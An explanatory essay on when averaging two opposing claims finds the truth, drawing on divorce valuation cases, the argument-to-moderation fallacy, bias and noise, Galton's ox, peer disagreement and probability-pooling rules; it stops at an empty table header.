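# When splitting the difference between opposing advocates is a bad way to find the truth

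## What splitting the difference means

Splitting the difference means settling a disagreement between two people by taking the midpoint of their positions. If one says 100 and the other says 60, the answer is 80. People do this when they haggle over a price, but also when they want to know which of two confident speakers is right and cannot judge the evidence. It takes no expertise and treats both speakers alike. Logic textbooks list a version of it as a fallacy, but averaging is also a respectable way to combine measurements.

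*Chad G. Potts v. Catherine A. Potts*, an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, describes how a trial judge split the difference in a divorce case in Alcorn County, Mississippi. Chad and Catherine disagreed about the value of their home, a house of about a thousand square feet on forty acres. Catherine submitted an appraisal of $138,000 from October 2011, and Chad submitted one of $86,000 from September 2014. The judge tried to find out why the figures differed, but the same firm had produced both appraisals, and Chad's answers ruled out changes in local property values and the removal or deterioration of any improvements. Having found no explanation, the judge averaged the two figures and valued the property at $112,000. Chad appealed, arguing that only the newer appraisal should have counted, but the Mississippi Court of Appeals held that the judge had discretion to split the difference.

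The *midpoint* of two claims is their equal-weight average, or half their sum. Splitting the difference means believing the midpoint. Facts about the house affect the result only by affecting the two claims.

### Settlement, hedge and estimate

The chancellor could have chosen $112,000 to be fair to both people, to be safe under uncertainty, or to estimate what the house would sell for. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the choice is open to different criticisms.

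A *settlement* is a division that the parties can accept. The Washington Times (2012) printed advice for a divorcing husband that each spouse should hire an appraiser and, if the appraisals come out at $450,000 and $500,000, they should agree on $475,000, so that neither can object that the value is too high or too low. Neither spouse has to believe that $475,000 is the true value. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* reproduces a much older settlement rule. If two people hold a garment and each claims all of it, each receives half. If one claims all and the other claims half, the first receives three quarters and the second receives one quarter. The reasoning, which notes hosted at NC State University set out as a formula, is that someone who claims only half concedes the other half, and the two then divide the disputed half equally. Both awards are midpoints. In the unequal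 case, the first person says he owns the whole garment, the second says the first owns half, and three quarters is midway between. The two claims cannot both be valid, but a judge can make the award without believing that anyone ever owned three quarters of the garment.

Political compromise works in a similar way. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, imagines Adele and Betty, who hold different moral views and so prefer different policies. Adele can still think her policy would be best if everybody accepted it, and also have reasons, such as respect for Betty, to adopt a policy between the two. In Kappel's account, the parties compromise on policy and can keep their moral convictions.

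Divorce judges have to settle a dispute and estimate the value of property in the same case, so appeal courts have had to say where one task ends and the other begins. In the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Sarah R. Bolduc v. Daniel J. Bolduc* (2023), one appraisal valued a home at $320,000 as of March 2019 and another valued it at $382,500 as of October 2021. The trial judge used the lower figure because Daniel had moved out in March 2019 and stopped paying toward the mortgage. The higher court threw out the valuation. Daniel's conduct might affect how the property should be divided, but the judge should have considered it only after independently assessing the appraisals to determine the home's value. The appraisals didn't necessarily conflict, since house prices can rise a good deal in two and a half years. If both were right, their midpoint of $351,250 was not the home's value on either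 date.

People can also mistake an old compromise for an estimate of the truth. Devolder and Douglas, in *The Epistemic Costs of Compromise in Bioethics*, suspect that this happened in the debate over embryonic stem cells. At first, one side held that such research is always wrong, and the other that it is no more problematic than research on other human cells. Some ethicists then defended an intermediate view: researchers may use embryos left over from fertility treatment but may not create embryos for research. Devolder and Douglas admit that motives are hard to reconstruct, but they find it plausible that some of these ethicists privately held the permissive view and thought the intermediate one was the best policy they could get. Later writers seeking a middle ground treated the intermediate view as one of the two extremes, and so reached a more restrictive position. If the intermediate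 view was a political concession, its popularity was poor evidence that it was correct.

A *hedge* is an act that limits the damage from being wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) discusses a now standard example. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the shaft that holds the miners saves all ten, and blocking the other drowns all ten. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner dies. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither, even though the rescuers know that blocking the right shaft would save everyone. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers would need to be more than 90 per cent confident of the miners'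 location before blocking a shaft would save more on average. These reasons for hedging are not reasons to believe that the miners are somewhere between the two shafts.

A change in the stakes can also change a hedge without changing the belief behind it. A driver at a blind country intersection may be nearly sure that no car is coming and should still slow down. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that if the only hazard were a mud puddle, the right choice could be different at the same odds. The chancellor's figure also makes sense as a hedge. If one of the two appraisals was correct, averaging them guaranteed an error of $26,000 but removed any risk of an error of $52,000. A judge who dislikes large errors could prefer that without any opinion about which appraisal to trust.

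An *estimate* is an opinion about how things are, and it can be wrong by some amount whether or not anybody finds it fair or prudent. Devolder and Douglas make the same distinction in ethics. They reserve the word "compromise" for a middle position that someone defends for practical reasons while thinking another position more likely to be correct, and they don't object to holding a middle position because it is probably true. A settlement at the midpoint can be sensible even when the midpoint is a terrible estimate, so arguments about whether the midpoint is a good guide to the truth apply only to estimates.

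### The argument to moderation

In the careless version of the estimate, someone infers that a position is true because it lies between two others. Logicians call this the *argument to moderation*. Palomar College's *False Compromise* uses "splitting the difference" for one form of it, in which someone presumes that extreme views are never true and rejects both without examining the arguments for either. A correspondent of the page's author traces the idea to William Hazlitt, who in an 1816 essay mocked the kind of critic who thinks that "truth lies in the middle, between the extremes of right and wrong". Politicians use a variant of the argument. A dictionary of argumentation hosted by the French research organisation CNRS gives the example of a politician who argues that a policy must be good because the far right and the far left both attack it.

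Palomar College's best example comes from National Public Radio in August 2019. The National Hurricane Center had said that Hurricane Dorian could make landfall anywhere between Miami and Charleston, and someone asked whether it would therefore probably hit Jacksonville, which is roughly halfway. The center's spokesman corrected the mistake, since the wide range meant only that nobody knew where the storm would land. A forecaster who had to name one town and was fined for every mile of error might still name Jacksonville as a hedge, but that would give people there no extra reason to board up their windows.

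The fallacy lies in the inference, and its conclusion may still be true. In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Aylicia D. Mickow vs. Cody F. Mickow* (2024), a husband and wife both valued their house at $215,000 in their own evidence, while an estate agent testifying for the wife valued it at $315,000 to $325,000. The trial judge found the two valuations "equally unrealistic" and gave reasons. The couple had paid $225,000 in 2019 and local prices had risen since, so $215,000 was too low. The agent had never been inside the house, and the wife's own lower figure undercut the agent's. The judge settled on $270,000, the exact midpoint of $215,000 and $325,000. The evidence gave good grounds for a value in between, but much weaker grounds for choosing $270,000 over $250,000 or $290,000. The opinion does not make clear whether the judge had reasons for that number or simply halved the gap.

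A similar rule applies to professional appraisers, who may value one house in several ways, for instance from recent sales nearby and from the cost of rebuilding it, and must then reconcile the results. Fannie Mae's *Valuation Analysis and Reconciliation* (2025), part of the American mortgage company's guide for lenders, requires the final value to lie within the range of those results but adds that reconciliation "must never be an averaging technique", except for a weighted average that the appraiser properly explains. The figures come from one appraiser rather than from opponents, but the appraiser still has to give a reason for choosing a value in the middle.

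The standard illustrations make the fallacy look easier to avoid than it is. In Logically Fallacious' *Argument to Moderation*, a seller says a car is worth $20,000, a buyer says $1, and the buyer proposes to call it $10,000. Everyone can see the mistake because they know roughly what cars cost, so they don't need the midpoint anyway. The fallacy is harder to avoid for a listener who doesn't know what cars cost and has only two numbers from two strangers. Telling that listener that the truth need not be in the middle is correct but doesn't help much, because they still have to form some belief about what the car is worth.

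### Who is speaking, and how a claim goes wrong

It matters whether the two speakers are estimators or advocates. An *estimator* aims only to be accurate. An *advocate* gains from moving the listener's belief in one direction. Devolder and Douglas describe one meteorologist who tells a hiking party that it will probably rain because she thinks so, and another who predicts rain to keep farmers happy despite thinking another forecast more likely. Even if both have the same training and data, only the first meteorologist's forecast is evidence about the weather.

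The farmers' meteorologist is insincere, but an advocate can be sincere. The agent in the Mickow case was the sister of the wife's new boyfriend, and the wife stood to gain from a high figure because the husband was the one living in the house. The agent denied any bias and pointed out that she could lose her licence for giving a false opinion, and she may well have been sincere. People are advocates if they gain from the answer going one way, and sincere people can lean that way through the evidence they look for or the figures they choose to submit. Catherine Potts submitted an appraisal made more than two years before the couple separated, so probably nobody inflated it for the divorce. But she and Chad each had a reason to submit the appraisal they did.

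Insincere advocates do not always overstate their views. Devolder and Douglas describe an ethicist who believes that the state may take organs from the dead regardless of their wishes. She tells the government only that it may do so where it can reasonably presume consent, because she expects the milder claim to increase the supply of organs more. They also describe writers who defend positions more extreme than their own to move opinion toward what they actually believe. In both cases the listener hears a number or position that differs from the speaker's belief, and cannot tell by how much.

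A simple equation covers all of these speakers:

claim = true value + bias + noise

The *claim* is the value the speaker states. *Bias* is the part of the error that leans the same way every time, and *noise* is the part that varies at random and averages out to zero. Suppose an appraiser values a hundred houses shortly before they sell, and her figures are $10,000 too high on average, with individual errors scattered widely around that average. The $10,000 is bias and the scatter is noise. Estimators and advocates both make noisy claims. An estimator can also be biased, for example because her method is faulty, but she has no stake in staying biased, whereas an advocate gains from errors that favor her side.

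The listener sees only the claims, and a single dispute gives little help in separating the true value from bias and noise. Subtracting one claim from the other cancels the true value, so the gap between two claims about the same thing is entirely error. If the Potts property held its value between 2011 and 2014, as Chad's testimony implied, the whole $52,000 gap was bias or noise, and nobody at the trial could say how much was each. The gap also doesn't show where the true value lies. The two appraisals could have been $52,000 apart whether the house was worth $86,000, $112,000 or $150,000.

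### Questions that have no middle

A house price can be any amount, but some questions have only two possible answers. A defendant either committed the crime or did not. If 1 means guilty and 0 means not guilty, the true value can't be the midpoint, 0.5. A juror can still reasonably be half sure, because a *degree of belief* of 0.5 describes how the evidence looks to the juror. Similarly, the rescuers in the mine think the ten miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, though all ten are in one of them.

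In an example from Palomar College, a lawyer says that twenty years in jail would be excessive for his client and proposes that everyone agree on ten. The lawyers can compromise on the length of a sentence, but that brings them no closer to knowing whether the client is guilty. Some disputes can't be settled this way at all. The CNRS dictionary cites the judgment of Solomon, in which two women claimed the same child.

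Splitting the difference on a yes-or-no question means averaging two probabilities. If a prosecutor is 90 per cent sure of guilt and a defence lawyer is 10 per cent sure, the midpoint is 50 per cent. The defendant is either guilty or not, so that figure is always 50 percentage points from the truth, but it may be exactly right or badly wrong as an estimate of how likely guilt is given the evidence.

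### The midpoint as a policy

Splitting the difference may work once by luck, but someone who does it as a policy across many disputes will accumulate whatever errors the rule tends to produce. So we should compare the rule with the listener's other options. The listener could believe one speaker outright, keep their earlier opinion, correct each claim for the bias they expect before averaging, or sometimes check the facts. Splitting the difference may do worse than a careful check but better than a coin toss.

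Whether taking the midpoint is a bad policy for a listener who wants the truth depends on the speakers as well as on the alternative it is compared with. The speakers' biases may be equal and opposite, or one may be far larger than the other. They may know in advance that the listener will average, as parties might when they submit figures to an arbitrator. How they were chosen also matters, because a producer who books one guest for each side can create *false balance*, an impression that the two views are more evenly supported than they are.

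## Why averaging works for honest estimates

The midpoint works best when both speakers are giving honest estimates. Suppose a house is worth $100,000, and two appraisers with nothing to gain value it at $90,000 and $120,000. Their errors are $10,000 and $20,000, so a listener who believed one of them at random would be wrong by $15,000 on average. The midpoint is $105,000, which is wrong by only $5,000, and the listener can calculate it without knowing anything about houses.

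### Claims on opposite sides of the truth

The errors cancel because one appraiser is too low and the other too high. Larrick and Soll call this *bracketing* in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). Two claims bracket the truth when it lies between them. If the appraisers had said 110 and 130, both would have been too high, by 10 and 30. Choosing one by coin toss would give an average error of 20. The midpoint, 120, would also be off by 20, so averaging would gain nothing.

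Averaging can fail to help in this way, but it can never do worse than the coin toss does on average. Let a and b be the two claims and t the truth. The error of the midpoint is

|(a + b)/2 − t| = ½ |(a − t) + (b − t)| ≤ ½ |a − t| + ½ |b − t|

The right-hand side is the average of the two individual errors. The inequality holds because a positive and a negative error partly cancel when added, while two errors with the same sign add up. When the claims bracket the truth, the midpoint beats the coin toss by exactly the size of the smaller error, which was 10 in the first example. When they don't, the midpoint and the coin toss tie. The same is true for two liars, but the midpoint can match or beat a coin toss between their claims and still be far from the truth.

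*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) works out when the midpoint of two claims is more accurate than even the closer one. If both claims are on the same side of the truth, the midpoint is always worse than the closer claim. If they are on opposite sides, the midpoint is better as long as the farther claim is less than three times as far from the truth as the closer one. For example, if the truth is 100 and the claims are 110 and 80, the midpoint is 95, which is better than 110. If the second claim is 70 instead, the midpoint is 90, which is exactly as wrong as 110, and anything below 70 makes the midpoint worse.

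These comparisons assume that the loss is *convex*, as Larrick and Soll put it, meaning that each extra unit of error is at least as bad as the one before. Some problems don't meet this condition. If two friends remember different combinations for a safe, the average of the two numbers won't open it, but one friend's number might.

On the other hand, if each extra unit of error costs more than the last, averaging helps even without bracketing. Statisticians often measure accuracy by squared error, which has this property. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) refers to a result called the *diversity prediction theorem*, which for two claims comes to this:

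squared error of the midpoint = average squared error of the claims − (half the gap between them)²

If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 120, their average squared error is 250 and half the gap between them is 15, so the midpoint's squared error is 250 − 15² = 25. If the estimates are 110 and 130, the midpoint's squared error is 500 − 10² = 400. That is still better than the average of 500 from choosing one estimate by coin toss, because the coin toss risks an error of 30.

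A wider disagreement does not by itself make the midpoint more accurate. If the appraiser who said 120 had said 160 instead, the average squared error would have risen from 250 to 1,850, and the midpoint would have been wrong by 25 instead of 5. The theorem compares the midpoint only with the claims people actually made, and people can widen the gap by making worse claims.

### Bias, noise and the better speaker

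To judge the midpoint as a policy, we need its average performance over many disputes. Each claim is the true value plus bias plus noise. Write bA and bB for the biases of speakers A and B, and nA and nB for their noise. The error of the midpoint is then (bA + bB)/2 + (nA + nB)/2. Let σA² and σB² be the *variances* of the noise, meaning the average of its square, and suppose that the noise is independent, so that A's random error gives no clue to B's. When we square the midpoint's error and average over many disputes, every product of a bias and a noise term averages to zero, and so does nA × nB. What remains is

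mean squared error of the midpoint = ((bA + bB)/2)² + (σA² + σB²)/4

If neither speaker is biased, the first term is zero. The second is (σA² + σB²)/4, half the expected squared error of choosing a speaker by coin toss. The midpoint also beats speaker A alone when (σA² + σB²)/4 < σA², which simplifies to σB² < 3σA². So for unbiased, independent speakers, averaging beats listening to the better one unless the other's error variance is at least three times as large. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same threshold in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. Herzog and Hertwig's factor of three is similar, but it applies to the actual errors in one case, while this one applies to squared errors averaged over many.

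Averaging two independent, honest estimates is more accurate than relying on the better speaker alone, as long as the worse speaker's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's. Suppose A is typically off by 10 and B by 15. The midpoint is typically off by about 9, so a listener does better by averaging than by believing A alone, even though A is the better appraiser. If B is typically off by 20, the midpoint is off by about 11, and the listener does better by believing A.

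But the listener has to know which speaker is A. With typical errors of 10 and 20, the listener has to pick the better speaker about 92 per cent of the time to beat the midpoint. Even with errors of 10 and 30, the figure is about 81 per cent. Track records help less than one might hope. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly fifty economists in a newspaper's forecasting panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months he ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation.

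A listener who knows roughly how the speakers compare can do better than simple averaging by weighting their estimates. The best weights are inversely proportional to the speakers' variances, so if one speaker's variance is three times the other's, the more accurate speaker should get 75 per cent of the weight. If the speakers' typical errors are 10 and 20, the best weights are 80 and 20 per cent, and the result is typically off by about 9, compared with 10 for the more accurate speaker alone. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that if one speaker's errors are 50 per cent larger than the other's, weighting beats simple averaging even when the listener misjudges the difference in ability by 50 per cent.

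How much averaging helps depends on how independent the speakers' errors are. If the two speakers' noise is equally large and has a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only a quarter of the variance instead of half, and if the correlation is 1 it removes nothing. Mannes and colleagues cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's result that a panel of less expert but independent judges can beat a more expert panel whose errors are correlated. The Potts judge may have had this problem, since a faulty method at the one firm could have made both figures wrong in the same way. Whole professions can also be biased in one direction. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* points out that households predicted the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 while central bankers and other experts played it down.

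Bias behaves differently from noise, because opposite biases cancel only if they are the same size. If one appraiser always goes 20 too high and the other always goes 20 too low, the midpoint has no bias. If one goes 30 too high and the other 10 too low, the midpoint is 10 too high on average, which is as biased as the low appraisal.

Adding more speakers does not fix this. With n speakers of each kind, all independent, the noise term shrinks to (σA² + σB²)/4n, but the bias term stays the same. Suppose the biases are +30 and −10 and each speaker's noise is typically 20. One speaker of each kind gives a midpoint that is typically off by about 17. Ten of each bring that down to 11, and a thousand of each to 10, where it stays. With a thousand of each, the average hardly changes from one sample of speakers to the next, so it looks very reliable, but it is still 10 too high. Yaniv and colleagues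 (2012) write that the average judgment should converge on the truth if the bias is small or zero.

### Galton's ox

The Victorian statistician Francis Galton found a crowd with almost no bias at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyses the 787 guesses left after he discarded 13 defective or illegible cards. The *median*, or middle guess, was 1,207 pounds, less than one per cent above the actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

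Galton had made some copying errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the correct median guess was 1,208. The mean guess was exactly the ox's weight.

Some of that accuracy was luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent and unbiased guesses would typically miss by about 2 pounds. The midpoint of two random visitors' guesses would typically miss by about 44 pounds, compared with 62 for one visitor. Hearing two speakers instead of one therefore gives a listener a useful improvement, but far less accuracy than averaging the whole crowd. Using the median, as Galton did, wouldn't help a listener with only two claims, since the median of two numbers is their midpoint.

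Galton plausibly attributed the crowd's accuracy to judgments "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory" and to a prize that encouraged people to do their best. Nobody's income depended on what the crowd believed about the ox. Suppose instead that half the visitors had been selling it by weight and had each added 100 pounds to their honest guess, while the other half had been buying it and had each subtracted 40. The mean would have been about 30 pounds too high, even with a million visitors.

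Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a general version of Galton's result. The median estimate becomes more accurate as a group grows if members judge independently and each is less than 50% likely to guess too low and also less than 50% likely to guess too high. They call these assumptions "very unrealistic", because people rely on shared evidence that can mislead them all at once. They also prove a weaker result that allows for misleading situations. Larger groups are still more reliable if members tend to be competent, but their reliability usually levels off short of certainty.

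### How people use a second opinion

Bracketing can be rarer than simple examples suggest. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date forty historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. The students' first guesses were typically off by about 130 years. Two students' guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6 per cent of the time, probably because people who don't know a date tend to be wrong in similar ways. Averaging a student's guess with that of another student chosen at random still reduced the error by about 7 per cent.

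Averaging helps more when people's errors are more varied. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes how the researcher Jack Soll asks his classes to guess the value of the nickels that fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle, which is $69. On average, one student's guess is off by $45, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. The second guess gives the biggest improvement, which is encouraging for someone who can hear only two opinions.

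Most people underestimate how much averaging reduces error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast film attendance, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked how large the error would be if someone averaged all five forecasts. Sixty-seven of the 96 answered 30, the average of the five errors. That would be correct only if all five forecasters erred on the same side for every film. Larrick and Soll had found the same mistake across a range of tasks, though people made it less often when they could easily see that the forecasts fell on both sides of the truth.

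People who misunderstand averaging also avoid it. Mannes and colleagues describe an experiment by Soll and Larrick in which people made an estimate, saw an adviser's, and could then revise their own. They kept their own figure 36.1 per cent of the time, switched to the adviser's 10.0 per cent of the time, and moved roughly halfway (40 to 60 per cent of the distance) only 17.5 per cent of the time. According to Bednarik and Schultze, people in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate outright nearly half the time and averaged about a fifth of the time, though in most cases the frequent averagers were more accurate than the frequent choosers.

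A listener weighing two other people's estimates, by contrast, has no estimate of their own to defend. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of others, even though they received identical feedback about accuracy in both situations. Averaging was sound in these experiments because nobody supplying the estimates gained from pulling the answer one way. People who also average the claims of opposing advocates may not notice that advocates do gain from doing so.

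### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers ask a similar question about how a person should respond to disagreement from an *epistemic peer*, someone who has equally good evidence and is equally good at judging it. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the standard example. Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly, adding a 20 per cent tip. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at mental arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen argues that the first friend should become much less confident in $43, and about as confident in $45 as in $43.

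Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends this as the *equal-weight view*. Before thinking about a question, you can estimate how likely you are to be the one who is right if you and a friend disagree about it in such circumstances. Elga holds that your confidence after the disagreement should match that estimate, which is one half if the friend is your peer. He argues that if you always favoured your own view, you would conclude after each disagreement that you were probably right and your friend probably wrong. After enough disagreements, you would seem to have good evidence that you were the better judge without ever having checked an answer, which is absurd.

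If two equally reliable friends calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill as $43 and $45, they should divide their confidence equally between the two figures rather than conclude that the share is $44. One of them has almost certainly made a slip, and averaging a correct answer with a wrong one gives another wrong answer. By contrast, when people guess the weight of an ox, everyone is a little wrong, and the truth may well be between two guesses. If both guessers are unbiased and equally accurate, and small errors are more common than large ones, the midpoint is the most likely value as well as the safest guess. So even if a listener is sure that two speakers are equally reliable, the listener still needs to know what kind of mistake they make.

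Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view neglects the evidence. Suppose two appraisers study the same sales records, which support a value of 100. One reads them correctly and says 100, while the other misreads them and says 140. If both give the two opinions equal weight, both end up at 120, and it no longer matters that the records support 100. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly argues that what it is reasonable to believe depends on the original evidence as well as on what people concluded from it, a position he calls the *total evidence view*. He adds that under the equal-weight view, two peers who misread the evidence in the same way would have no reason to change their minds. As in the case of 110 and 130, the errors go in the same direction, so comparing the opinions doesn't reveal them.

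Defenders of equal weight reply that the careful appraiser can't tell by introspection that she is the careful one, since the careless appraiser feels just as sure. Christensen later argued that you should assess the other person's reliability independently of the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you by saying they had reached the wrong answer. Jennifer Lackey (2010) allows more exceptions. If a friend insists that two plus two is five, you can conclude that something is wrong with the friend, partly because you know that you are sober and not joking. Christensen accepts something similar in the restaurant case, where you needn't give equal weight to a friend who says that each share is more than the whole bill. Elga himself argued in 2010 that because philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about the equal-weight view, someone who applies it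 to everything must also give up some confidence in the view itself.

Much of this dispute concerns people who have already evaluated the evidence. A listener who can't evaluate it has no reasoning of their own to defend, so they lack the main reason for departing from equal weight. Kelly's point still matters to a listener who can evaluate some of the evidence, as the judge in the Mickow divorce could.

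### Whether advocates are peers

Two advocates can have the same qualifications and the same documents and still not be peers. If the friend who says $45 is collecting everyone's money, will pay the restaurant, and keeps whatever is left over, she is no worse at arithmetic, but the others now have a reason to doubt that $45 is simply what she calculated. If the true share is $43, she makes $8 from the four of them. The equal-weight view is about opinions, and an advocate's claim may not be what she believes.

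Elga's test can take this into account, because it depends on how likely each person is to be right in the circumstances of the disagreement, including who gets paid. Before hearing any figures, a listener could consider whether a seller's or a buyer's appraiser is likely to be closer to the truth. Sometimes the listener has no idea, and then there is a respectable argument for the midpoint. The argument is that any reason to shift the estimate toward one figure is matched by an equally good reason to shift it toward the other.

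Advocates' claims have one advantage over honest estimates because they are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the truth. The students in Basel mostly erred in the same direction, whereas a buyer's appraiser and a seller's appraiser have reasons to err in opposite directions. When two claims do fall on opposite sides, their midpoint is always closer to the truth than a claim picked at random would be on average. But if the seller's appraiser is more than three times as far from the truth as the buyer's, the buyer's figure is more accurate than the midpoint.

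Not knowing which advocate is more biased is different from having evidence that they are equally biased. Suppose that in every dispute one advocate exaggerates by 30 and the other by 10, and the listener doesn't know which is which. The midpoint will be wrong by 10 every time, too high in some disputes and too low in others. If the larger exaggerator is equally likely to be on either side, these errors average out to zero, and the listener cannot improve on the midpoint from the claims alone. Now suppose the listener learns that the seller always exaggerates by 30. The listener can then get every value exactly right by subtracting 10 from the midpoint.

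## What the midpoint of two probabilities depends on

Two people who disagree about a house price both use dollars, so the midpoint of their claims is a single number. The midpoint of two probabilities is less simple. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1 per cent and a pessimist puts it at 90 per cent, a gap about as wide as the one between published probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The midpoint of these percentages is about 45 per cent.

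But the listener could write the claims as *odds*, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. The optimist's odds are 1 to 999 and the pessimist's are 9 to 1. The natural middle of two ratios is their *geometric mean*, the square root of their product, which here is about 1 to 10.5, or a probability of 8.7 per cent. The listener could also multiply the odds without taking the square root, which gives 1 to 111, or about 0.9 per cent.

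*Linear pooling* averages the probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, and *multiplicative pooling* multiplies the odds. All three treat the speakers alike, and the right choice depends on why they disagree.

### Scales

Dietrich and List point out that averaging is meaningful only if the scale isn't arbitrary. Two temperature forecasts have the same average whether they are averaged in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But experts can measure the severity of earthquakes on an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one, and the averages differ. In the earlier example of a seller who says a car is worth $20,000 and a buyer who says $1, the midpoint is about $10,000 on an ordinary scale and $141 on a logarithmic one.

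The choice of scale matters most when probabilities are near 0 or 100 per cent. If the optimist had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean would still be about 45 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds would drop from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent.

The choice of rule doesn't matter to a listener who only wants to know whether the disaster is more likely than not. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that all three rules give a result above 50 per cent exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. But a town that would evacuate if the risk were above 5 per cent would leave based on the first two figures and stay based on the third.

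### If one speaker is right and the other is wrong

The arithmetic mean is correct when the two probabilities describe alternative cases and only one applies. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, someone asks about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. A claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true of one city and an 80 per cent chance of being true of the other. If the person is equally likely to mean either city, the claim has a 55 per cent chance of being true.

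Similarly, a listener may think that either the optimist or the pessimist has judged the evidence correctly, but have no idea which. The figures of 0.1 per cent and 90 per cent then each have a one-half chance of being right, so the listener's own probability should be their average, about 45 per cent. A listener who trusts one speaker more should use a weighted average, with each figure weighted by the probability that its speaker is right.

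Linear pooling is also convenient. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe a theorem about questions with more than two possible answers. If the pooled probability of each event must depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and the group must keep any opinion everyone shares, then linear pooling is the only option. One benefit of linear pooling is that nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of topics.

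But with linear pooling, the result can depend on whether you average before or after learning new evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two coins. One friend thinks each coin has a one-third chance of landing heads, and another thinks two-thirds. Both think the flips are unrelated, so if the first coin lands heads, neither changes their mind about the second, and the midpoint for the second coin is still 1/2. Suppose instead that you average their probabilities for each pair of outcomes before the first flip. Your probability of two heads is the midpoint of 1/9 and 4/9, which is 5/18, and your probability of a head followed by a tail is 4/18. If the first coin then lands heads, your probability that the second will too is 5/9.

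Easwaran and colleagues count this against averaging. They also object that the averaged opinion treats the flips as related when both friends say they are not. But if you think one friend is right and don't know which, 5/9 is correct. The first head was twice as likely on the second friend's view, so you should now trust that friend twice as much as the first. The weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. The mistake is to go back to equal weights after seeing the evidence.

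That mistake can be large. Suppose a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. The optimist moves from 0.1 to 1 per cent and the pessimist from 90 to 99 per cent, so the midpoint is now 50 per cent. A listener who averaged beforehand and then took the sign into account would move from 45 to 89 per cent. If one of the speakers is right, 89 per cent is the correct answer, because the sign was nine times as likely on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's. Someone who splits the difference again after every new piece of evidence therefore never learns which speaker to trust more.

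The result of repeatedly splitting the difference also depends on the order of the speakers. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, three people give probabilities of 30, 50 and 80 per cent. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 60 per cent. Starting with the first and third gives 52.5 per cent.

### If both speakers have the same evidence

Dietrich and List recommend the geometric mean when everyone has the same information and differs only in how they interpret it, as might happen after a long discussion. Their main argument is that it no longer matters whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. If you take the geometric mean of the two speakers' odds, you end up at 48.7 per cent whether they both learn of the warning sign beforehand or you learn of it afterwards. With linear pooling, someone could change the group's opinion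 by choosing whether to reveal a fact before or after the averaging.

This argument does not uniquely support 8.7 per cent, since it applies equally to a geometric mean that gives one speaker more weight. Dietrich and List concede that some more complicated rules pass the same test, and that there is still no fully compelling set of principles that only geometric pooling satisfies.

Tammet and colleagues describe a different situation in which the geometric mean is exactly right. The speakers have separate evidence and start from even odds, but both are overconfident and report the square of the odds their evidence supports. Someone whose evidence supports odds of 4 to 1, for example, reports 16 to 1. If the optimist and the pessimist did this, their evidence supported odds of about 1 to 32 and 3 to 1. Multiplying those gives 1 to 10.5, the same as the geometric mean of the odds they stated.

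### If the speakers have separate evidence

If the speakers are not overconfident and have independent evidence, the listener should multiply the odds. Easwaran and colleagues call their multiplicative rule *Upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others", a credence being a degree of belief. If the two probabilities are p and q, the result is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

They illustrate it with an example from Christensen. A doctor is 97 per cent sure of the right dosage, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out independently is 96 per cent sure. The midpoint is 96.5 per cent, so averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence after a colleague agreed with her. Upco gives more than 99.8 per cent, because two competent doctors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Easwaran and colleagues add that you can give someone's opinion the same weight as your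 own without averaging, since Upco also treats the two opinions alike.

The formula is correct only if the speakers started from 50 per cent. Each speaker's odds already include the starting odds, or *prior*, so multiplying them counts the prior twice. Tammet and colleagues correct this by dividing by the prior odds once. The correction greatly changes the result for the optimist and the pessimist.

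| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
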